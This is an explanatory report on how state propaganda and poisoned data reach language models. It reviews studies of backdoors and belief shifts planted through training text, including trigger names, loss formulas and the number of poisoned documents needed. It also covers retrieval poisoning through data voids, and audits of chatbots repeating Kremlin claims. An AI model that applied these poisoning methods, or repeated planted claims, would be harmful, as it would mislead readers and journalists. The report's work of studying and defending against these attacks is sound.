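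There is better evidence that some Russian operators want to reach models. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a conference there that the more diverse the information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI". Stronger evidence comes from 73 leaked files that Bloomberg obtained from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions for spreading disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that a plan for Germany mentions 200,000 web pages and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Most of the files carry no company logo, but European officials thought them genuine, and Bloomberg independently confirmed that the 42 websites in the screenshots existed.

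The Social Design Agency doesn't run the Pravda sites, so its plans don't show why those sites exist. The plans also record only the agency's targets, which are not evidence that any model changed.

### What reached the archive and what reached a model

In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that searched the Common Crawl archive for pages from several known propaganda operations. The archive is a sensible place to look because it supplies all of the FineWeb corpus and 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3.

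In November 2024 Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000. That is only 0.002% of the number of pages in one monthly release, but they cover a narrow range of subjects. If few other sources cover one of those subjects, even a small number of pages could make up much of a model's training data on it. DFRLab expects the pages to "almost certainly skew" what future models write about matters of interest to Russia, which assumes that developers will leave them in the training data.

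To see whether archived propaganda had reached a model, the researchers ran the same kind of completion test as Waight and colleagues on Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, using the openings of known articles. They couldn't test the Pravda articles this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles after that. They tested older material instead, with mixed results:

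| Source | In Common Crawl | In Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Too recent to test |
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| RRN, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No trace found |
| Articles on the Chinese-linked Glassbridge sites | Empty shells in the pages checked | No trace found |
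| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | One reproduced almost word for word |

Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its articles did not reach the archive because their text, like that of the advertisements, loads only when a browser runs a script. Their absence seems to have been an accident of web design. The firms' press releases are built differently, and the model could complete one from the state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War. It had also learned some of the firms' phone numbers.

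The RT article's wording was evidently in the training data, whether from RT or from a site that copied it. DFRLab takes Llama 3.1 405B's failure to recite RRN to show that being in the archive doesn't guarantee being in a model. Meta does filter and deduplicate its data, but the failure is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on RRN, because a model can train on a text without being able to recite it. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a test in which a 30-billion-parameter model was given the first halves of 965 documents from its own training data. Its continuation overlapped substantially with the original for only 51 of them, and 36 of those were translations or computer code. Llama 3.1 405B is far larger and may well remember more, so its failure is still some evidence. The RT article was also easier to recite because the same text had been captured at least 17 times.

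The audit shows that Pravda pages are in a public archive that many developers use, but not that any model has trained on them. At least one developer, the Latvian company Tilde, has deliberately kept them out. Its *TildeOpen LLM* team removed the Pravda network's addresses from its corpus, along with those of Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

After removing addresses, the team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text, so it sorted the documents into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including some honest ones, and the team acknowledges that heavy filtering may have reduced the model's knowledge of Russian society. The team thinks some propaganda probably remained, and it did not test the finished model for political slant.

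*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a blocklist of known propaganda sites misses. Trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. The blocklist missed most of the marked results, because mainstream sites carry such material too. Language models that read the text did better, but the smaller ones often misclassified articles about a narrative as supporting it. A developer who filters a training corpus by address would face the same problem, although the study tested only search results.

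Material from blocked sites can reappear on other sites, such as Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly half of the links were on Russian-language pages, and 580 were on Ukrainian-language pages. A link alone adds no propaganda to a corpus, but an editor's summary of the linked article can, because developers trust Wikipedia and are unlikely to block it.

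The risk is probably greater in languages with little text online because, as Graf and colleagues note, less planted text is needed to make up a large share of the total. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official whom Baker and Bengani interviewed, says companies may also not employ enough people who read such languages to notice manipulative sources. Neither tested this, but it fits the high shares of state media that Li and colleagues found in Uyghur and Belarusian.

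### Whether a poisoned model needs retraining

DFRLab considers planted training text a worse problem than planted search results. A company can block a bad site from its search tool, but once a model has trained on the site's content, DFRLab argues, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

The experiment by Graf and colleagues contradicts this as a general rule. Their post-training removed more than 85% of the shift in the two largest models, even though it wasn't designed to counter the planted comments. A developer could get that much improvement without retraining from scratch.

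This result calls for caution because the largest of these models had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in the Llama model that DFRLab tested. The share of the shift that remained fell as model size increased to 709 million parameters and then rose again, so we can't assume that it is close to zero in a commercial model. A weaker effect on output also doesn't mean that the model has lost what it learned, as Tam's work on Llama's partisan patterns showed.

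DFRLab's argument rests on the 250-document experiment, which dealt with backdoors. A preference for Boeing can appear in any text that compares aircraft makers, so general post-training has many opportunities to weaken it. A backdoor appears only with its trigger, which clean post-training examples are unlikely to contain. Retraining is therefore easier to justify for backdoors than for slanted text like Pravda's. Ordinary post-training probably weakens such slant, but neither DFRLab nor Graf and colleagues measured how much it does so in a full-sized commercial model.

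## What poisoned training does to a model's writing

Poisoned training text can plant a backdoor, which changes a model's writing only when a trigger is present, or cause a belief shift, which changes what the model writes about a subject whenever it comes up. Researchers use "belief" as shorthand for a measurable preference, in which the model gives one claim a higher probability than a competing one. A model with a shifted belief might state in every article about Eastmere's buses that the service makes a profit. A tester could find that belief by asking about the service's finances, without guessing a trigger.

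### A summariser that flatters one name

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) introduced the idea of a backdoor that slants news. Earlier backdoors made a model produce something wrong, such as a false label or a mistranslated word. This one relies on the fact that an article has many acceptable summaries, some more favourable than others. The "spun" summariser works normally until a chosen name appears in the article, and then leans towards the more favourable of the acceptable summaries. Spinning only works on tasks with more than one right answer, so a model can choose a favourable verb to describe a 7–4 vote but can't change the count without making an error.

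The training has two main goals, which a simplified formula combines:

total loss = α × (summary loss) + (1 − α) × (sentiment loss).

The summary loss is low when the model's summary is close to one that a person wrote. The sentiment loss applies to articles that contain the name and is low when a separate program, a sentiment classifier, rates the summary as positive. The number α sets the balance between the two losses. Two smaller terms keep summaries accurate when the name appears and stop the positive tone from spreading to other articles.

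The researchers trained a 140-million-parameter model on about 204,000 BBC articles. They tested it on about 11,000 others, once unchanged and once with the trigger word "Bolshevik" in place of a name. They measured quality with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words between a model's summary and a human one.

| Summariser | ROUGE-1 | Summaries rated positive |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.7 | 41.2% |
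| Spun model, trigger absent | 41.9 | 40.3% |
| Spun model, trigger present | 40.2 | 65.3% |

The trigger raised the share of positive summaries by 24 points and lowered measured quality by only 1.5 points. In one example about a former mining area in Scotland, the original model described Livingston as home to some of the last mining communities. The model with positive spin wrote of "a strong sense of optimism about the future", while the one with negative spin wrote that residents were disappointed. Both slanted summaries scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the original model's (37.3 and 35.7, against 32.1). ROUGE counts shared words and doesn't check whether a summary is true or fair, so a publisher who chose among these summaries by score would have picked a slanted one.

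A careful prompt sets off this kind of backdoor just as a careless one does. A reporter who wants an article about Eastmere's mayor has to name the mayor, or paste in notes that do, and the name is the trigger, so the attacker needs no access to the prompt. Asking for accuracy does little, because the training already rewarded summaries that were both accurate and flattering. Asking for neutrality does conflict with the spin, but these summarisers took only an article as input, with no instructions, so the experiments couldn't test whether that would help.

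Many kinds of name worked. "Twitter" and "Mercedes" each raised the positive share to about 70%, and an invented person, "Mark De Man", raised it to 68%. An attacker could therefore choose a new politician whom the corpus does not mention. "Prime Minister" and "United Nations" raised the share by only about 10 points.

These scores call for caution. The classifier that graded the summaries had also guided the training, and its developers had trained it on Yelp reviews. The model could score well with words that no news editor would accept, and one "positive" summary reported that "a badass lion" had escaped from a national park. A spun text generator, built on the small model GPT-2, scored 94.4% positive, but one of its sample articles used "fantastic" four times. Some stories stayed negative because no coherent summary of them could be cheerful. On a collection of articles from 38 news publishers,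 the trigger raised the score by only about 2.5 points.

The main result also required control of the training process. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed only the training data, the positive share rose to 53.7%, an increase about half as large as in the main result. They added almost 80,000 poisoned articles and summaries, or 28% of the final training set. Someone who supplied the whole data set could add that much, but a stranger who left comments on websites could not. The researchers also did not test whether the slanted summaries persuaded anyone.

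The trigger can also be a type of assignment. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones used in post-training, so that models would insert a chosen name, place, year or animal into one kind of creative writing. Across 12 models and many settings, the chosen item appeared in an average of 38.8% of the requested poems, but in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks. The rate fell with length, from 34% in texts of 100 words to 12% in texts of 1,000. Mentioning a country in a poem is very different from slanting an article, and the researchers didn't test news. But if "write a news brief" can serve as a trigger, a reporter can't avoid it by choosing different names.

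### What 250 documents can do

The figure of 250 documents, on which DFRLab based its argument about retraining, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their percentage of the corpus. Researchers had usually described poison as a percentage, which implies that larger models should be safer, because the same percentage of a larger corpus is more text than an attacker can plant. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text.

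The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, by checking how improbable the text became. They also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when triggered, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

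These results don't show that 250 documents could make a model persuasive or slanted. To slant the news, a model has to fit its writing to the facts of each story, which it doesn't have to do to produce gibberish. Switching to German is somewhat closer to slant, since the text stays coherent, but it expresses no opinion. Any editor would notice gibberish or German at once, whereas slant is effective because it goes unnoticed. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

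Even for gibberish, the figure of 250 refers to long documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each. That is roughly 30 times the length of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text.

Souly and colleagues also say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they didn't put the poisoned models through realistic post-training. Further pretraining on clean data weakened the switch to German, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

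Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether poisoning survives post-training, using a far larger dose. They poisoned 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on it. Three of the four effects they tried survived post-training: producing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt, and favouring a chosen side in comparisons. The fourth, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, did not. Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the corpus was poisoned. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that backdoors from pretraining can survive clean post-training, including training by rewards, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that ordinary text can set them off. Their backdoors changed the actions of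 software agents, not the slant of prose.

### Clean text can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean training text strengthened the effect of poison instead of diluting it. In one, they trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 600 exchanges in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an American name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. When they then asked the model general questions under the name Michael, only 8.1% of its answers read as if written in the 19th century. They repeated the training with 20,000 clean exchanges added, in which users with other names asked the same thing and got modern bird names. The share rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

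The researchers suggest that the model gives Michael old-fashioned answers to unrelated questions because it has learned to associate that style with his name. In the poisoned examples, the question about birds and the name Michael always occur together, so either could be what goes with the old-fashioned answer. In the clean examples, bird questions from other people get modern answers, which leaves the name as the best predictor of the old style.

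In another experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German words, and a model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the training data, the model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael, so a developer who tested only the poisoned lists would have found them harmless.

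The effect needs a trigger, a minimum amount of poison, and clean examples that closely match the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated clean text weakened the effect. A newspaper that trains a model on its own archive would have plenty of matching text, since its articles share a format and are mostly about other people. But Clarke and colleagues worked with small models in late-stage training and didn't test news, so their result doesn't show how much contrasting text matters in a web-scale corpus.

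### False claims that need no trigger

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one of the effects that survived post-training was a belief shift that made models favour one side in comparisons. It needed no trigger, so any user who asked for the comparison could get the biased answer. After post-training, one model stated that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The poison had also taught other preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones. Graf and colleagues later found that post-training removed most of a similar preference in their larger models, so whether the bias survives probably depends on how the developer trains the model.

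Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how the amount of false text in training affects a model's answers. They took Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on text about 52 simple facts, written in styles such as news reports, encyclopedias and forum posts. Some of the text gave the right answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one. In one false news item, hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck.

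| Share of the added text that was false | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for all doses from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show a much lower figure for the 50% dose. Most of the change was from right answers to wrong ones. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so readers would not have seen any extra hesitation to alert them. When the researchers asked the models to justify the false answers, versions from early in training wrote coherent explanations with invented supporting facts. Later versions kept the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition.

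The doses are extreme because the added text contained only the tested claims, so "10% false" means 10% of everything the model read about those facts during this training. That may be realistic for a data void, where one network supplies much of what exists on a subject, but it is a poor guide to well-covered subjects such as the capital of France.

### What the bushfire models wrote

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the experiment closest to news. It concerns Facebook posts from January 2020, during the Australian bushfires, which stated that New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, 24 of them on charges of deliberately lighting fires.

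Tian and Rizoiu continued training a small Qwen model on excerpts from the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. (The main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix calls it Qwen2.5-1.5B.) The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers trained three models on each kind of text and gave each model 12 writing tasks, such as summaries and public briefings. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson.

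In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts asserted that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The claim appeared in seven of nine answers to requests for a briefing. One of these prompts asked only for a short news brief about the police update of 6 January, which is close to what a reporter might type.

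Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the false figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A fact checker who searched for 183 would have missed the other eight answers. To find out which part of the posts the models had learned the story from, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. They trained three models on each version and collected 12 answers per version.

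| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, "arrests for arson" | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people, charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people, "arrests for arson" | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the arrest story from the wording alone, even when the correct number appeared next to it. This is the best evidence from these experiments that planted text can slant an article, because the models were responding to ordinary requests for prose and the slant was in how they described the event. It also suggests that correcting the figures in a draft isn't enough to remove the slant.

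The experiment was small and tested only one claim. The three models trained on the false posts included the arrest story in 2 to 8 of 12 answers, depending on the model. The models were also often inaccurate, whatever their training. Some of those trained on corrected posts wrote that 14 people faced charges, and even models trained on fully accurate passages seldom gave a complete and correct account.

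When the prompt itself explained the difference between arrests, charges and other legal action, the arrest claim no longer appeared in any of the 12 answers from the models trained on false posts, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. A reporter who pastes the police statement into the prompt may therefore get a much better draft, at least on the points the statement covers.

### Why asking the model about the facts is a poor test

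An editor might hope to expose a shifted belief by questioning the model directly. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with eight models trained on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They measured whether a model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one, and compared this with the results of a game. In the game, a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four named cities.

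When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. But its accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers often led it to a third city. Relying on the direct question would therefore overestimate how often the false claim itself appears in later work and miss the other errors.

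Games could switch to the false capital even when the model answered correctly. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that switched from the true capital to the false one. The doses were again very high. In the runs with the two smallest models, false statements made up about 21% of the training text at the lower dose and 35% at the higher one.

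More training on other subjects did not remove the false capitals. After another round of training on geography that left out the affected countries, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true facts restored the direct answers. But in one set of runs, where the false statements had replaced the true ones, accuracy in the game after this correction was 10.8%, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4% after the same correction for models without the false training. This comparison comes from three runs of one small model, and a similar experiment that left the true statements in place found no consistent loss.

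### No proven case outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, the researchers themselves poisoned the models. None of the papers identifies a newsroom tool or commercial assistant that someone had poisoned to slant its writing, and Tian and Rizoiu state that they are not suggesting any deployed model trained on the bushfire posts. None of the experiments combines the conditions of a real attack on news, in which a small amount of text planted on the open web would have to make a full-sized model with commercial post-training write slanted articles.

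A real case would also be hard to prove. A spun model passes ordinary quality tests, and even if somebody noticed its flattering articles about one politician, the slant could still be accidental. The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that no real cases exist.

In the real incident that Tian and Rizoiu describe, Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers. Alexa had taken them from misleading online sources, so the cause was the choice of sources, not poisoned training.

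## Planted pages found by search while the model writes

As the Alexa case suggests, someone can slant a draft without changing the model's training. Many assistants now search the web while they write, so publishing a page that a search tool later finds can be enough.

### From query to draft

Suppose the Eastmere reporter asks an assistant for 300 words on the fare vote, with some background on the bus service's finances. The assistant turns the request into one or more search queries, such as "Eastmere bus deficit". The reporter doesn't usually see these queries, but the wording of the request affects them. A request that mentions waste is likely to produce a query that matches pages about waste.

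A search engine then ranks pages against each query. An older method called BM25 scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, and gives rare words more weight. Newer "dense" methods turn the query and the page into lists of numbers and compare the lists, so they can match text that makes the same point in different words. Commercial engines add other signals, such as how many sites link to a page. A false page can do well on all of these scores because none of them measures truth.

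The software takes passages from the top few pages and adds them to the prompt, usually with the name of each site. The model then writes the draft, giving each possible next token the probability

p(xₜ | instructions, request, d₁, …, dₖ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ).

Here d₁ to dₖ are the retrieved passages, x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the draft so far, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Data poisoning changes θ, whereas a planted page only has to supply one of the passages and leaves θ unchanged, so a tester who examines the model with its search tool switched off will find nothing wrong.

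*GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, calls this "RAG poisoning". RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for writing with the help of search. This kind of poisoning is much quicker than poisoning a training corpus, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for somebody to train a model on the page. The page only has to rank well for one query on the day a reporter uses the model.

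Much of the technique comes from marketing. Companies already pay specialists to get their pages retrieved and cited by AI assistants, which is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Miller's *AI Manipulation* counts more than 50 such firms and puts the market at $1.01 billion in 2025. Demos warns that governments could use the same methods, though it does not accuse these firms of working for governments. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked Russian plans for "Project 2026", a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence which sources search engines and AI systems treat as reliable.

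### Data voids

Data voids matter for retrieval because a search is most likely to return a planted page when few other pages cover the topic. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, gives an example. Russian state media reported that Russian troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, this had not happened, so mainstream outlets had published nothing about it. A search for the village's capture therefore found mostly the Russian reports.

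GDI's researchers asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye. Some answers stated the capture as fact. Others attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a warning, or said there was no evidence for it. A reporter who asked only once could have got any of these answers.

Volnoye also shows that a propagandist can create a void. Honest outlets don't report events that never took place, so the only pages about an invented event are the planted ones until somebody debunks the story. Unusual names help too. Lawfare describes false corruption stories, spread by a Russian campaign called Storm-1516, that featured luxury properties such as the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus. Few other pages would mention such a place in connection with Ukraine, and several chatbots repeated the stories as fact.

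A search tool can also find less coverage of a subject than exists, because it can't open many of the good articles. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by FDD, a US think tank that wants AI companies to rank state media lower, notes that leading newspapers in democracies usually have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state outlets from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read.

### How models choose among the retrieved pages

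Some sources gain an advantage both in ranking and later, when the model decides which passages in its prompt to use and cite. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model favours one political side when making this choice.

They collected 1,340 pairs of news passages from 2024. Each pair covered the same event, with one passage from a left-leaning American outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, as rated by the website AllSides. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a question that both passages could answer. Human judges checked 50 of the pairs and found the two passages equally relevant in 94% of them. The researchers then had five models answer the questions from the two passages and cite what they used. They measured the balance as

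citation preference = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%.

A score of zero means an even split. All five models leaned left, with scores from 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o scored 9.2%, so about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning outlet. Six ordinary search programs ranked the same pairs and scored between −2.8% and 1.6%, so the lean came mainly from the models.

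The outlet's name mattered more than the text. Most of the preference disappeared when the researchers removed the names, and it largely followed the names when they swapped them without changing the text. The models could identify an outlet's leaning from its name alone with an accuracy of 81% for the weakest model and almost 100% for GPT-4o, but none did better than 64% from the text alone.

Dai and colleagues interpret this as political bias, but the models may simply trust some outlets more than others. The scores would look the same if the outlets they trust most happened to be ones that AllSides rates as left-leaning. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* supports this reading. It tested twelve models and found that several strongly preferred certain sources, that these preferences could outweigh the content, and that higher trust in particular outlets explained the leftward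 skew in news recommendations.

A model that favors familiar names should be partly protected against planted pages, because an unknown site has to compete with well-known ones. But this also gives propagandists a reason to publish under a familiar name. Dai and colleagues warn that publishers could get right-leaning articles cited more often by releasing them under left-leaning names, and The Cipher Brief lists cloned websites among Russia's existing tactics.

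The researchers also tried two careful prompts. One asked for unbiased answers with citations, and the other told the model to analyse the possible political bias of each passage before answering. The leftward preference grew in nearly every case, and the researchers did not establish why. The effect on readers may be small, because a 55 to 45 split still gives both sides plenty of citations. The study counted citations but did not measure slant in the answers. It also gave the models only two short passages at a time, and it used American outlets and models that are now old.

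### Six audits with very different results

Six audits have tried to measure how often planted or state-controlled pages from Russian or other hostile-state sources get into what chatbots write. Their headline figures range from 4% to 71%.

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Its report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested 15 claims and asked about each in an innocent, a leading and a malign way. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that this produced 450 answers. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the claim in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

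Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested that result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, running each prompt four times per chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site.

Demos studied one source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries, founded it, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and questioned five models about them in English, German and French. GDI's audit examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims.

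The two largest audits are also the most recent. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave during Latvia's parliamentary election. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, used software to generate questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and received nearly 90,000 answers, according to their account of the study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

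| Audit | Questions | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from Pravda sites, in three wordings | Answers repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims, most of them very specific | Answers supporting the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | Answers endorsing the claims or treating them as a legitimate part of debate | 16.6% |
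| GDI, October 2026 | Claims chosen because they fell in data voids | Answers repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Answers in line with Kremlin narratives | Under 10%, and lower for ordinary questions |

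These figures don't contradict each other as much as they seem to, because they answer different questions.

### Why the figures differ

The choice of questions explains much of the spread. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of its answers about data voids and 3% of its other answers. An audit with questions only about voids would find a rate of 70%. The rate would be about 37% if half of the questions concerned voids, and about 10% if a tenth did. One chatbot could therefore produce results close to GDI's, NewsGuard's and Greene and Shapiro's.

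Alyukov and colleagues found this pattern in their own data. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from ten very specific prompts, five taken from NewsGuard and five written to match Pravda stories. The other three prompts concerned widely debunked claims, and none of their 96 answers cited a Pravda site.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots three questions on each of five topics from the war in Ukraine. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to the neutral questions, 18% of answers to the biased ones, and 24% of answers to those that demanded evidence for a fixed view. The questions in the last group were all written as if by a journalist, and one asked for examples of Ukraine "forcibly grabbing men off the street" to conscript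 them. A real reporter might well ask for such examples without wanting to spread propaganda.

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Size alone can't explain an overstatement, because a small sample makes a figure less certain but is as likely to make it too low as too high. NewsGuard's 450 answers came from only 15 claims. If every chatbot had responded the same way to each claim, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points in either direction. The real margin is probably smaller, since the chatbots disagreed. Greene and Shapiro's stronger point is that earlier researchers picked their questions in ways outsiders could not check.

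Language made the largest difference in the Latvian audit, where assistants cited hostile-state sources more than eight times as often in Russian as in Latvian. The same researchers found a rate of 20.9% for Russian answers about the Swedish election, but ISD found little difference between English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Russian seems to be an exception, probably because so much Russian-language news comes from state outlets. This agrees with the earlier finding that AI systems cite state-controlled outlets more when users ask in a country's own language.

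The audits also differed in what they counted as a fault. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then warned against it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, which is still high but much closer to the other audits' figures.

A chatbot can cite a planted page without supporting its claims. Of the 34 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found a Pravda link, only four used it to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, while the others presented the Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports". In the Latvian audit, the answers were generally factual but rarely identified state-owned sources as such. Counting links can therefore exaggerate the faults in a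 chatbot's answers, but it can also miss claims repeated without a link to their source. Greene and Shapiro measured repetition, uncorrected Kremlin viewpoints and citations separately, and a different company's model did best on each.

Some of the spread must come from the models themselves. Demos, for example, tested GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI told Euronews that it had since retired that model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. A tool that a newspaper builds on a cheap model may be closer to what Demos tested than to a consumer chatbot.

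### Deliberate grooming or gaps in the news?

The audits also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard blames LLM grooming by the Pravda network, and Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids.

It is reasonable to suspect grooming. The leaked plans show that some Russian operators want to influence AI systems, and the Pravda sites seem better suited to crawlers than to readers. Seven of the eight chatbots that named their sources in NewsGuard's test cited specific Pravda articles. NewsGuard also asked the ten chatbots why Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. He hadn't, but six repeated the claim as fact, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. An operator can benefit from a few answers like this even if most answers are unaffected.

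Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links only in answers to very specific questions, and almost all of those answers came from Copilot. They argue that this points to data voids, because if the network had flooded search results in general, its pages should also appear in answers to broad questions. Other audits also suggest that the network's reach is small. ISD found only two Pravda links in 300 answers. In the Latvian audit, the network accounted for 1% of citations to hostile-state sources. A campaign targeting the election might have increased such citations beforehand, but the audit found no increase.

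But the two explanations are compatible, because a data void explains why a page ranked well and grooming explains why somebody published it. A propagandist who understands search would aim for subjects that nobody else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose. Their result is good evidence that the Pravda network can't outrank major news outlets on major stories, but much weaker evidence that nobody is trying to reach chatbots.

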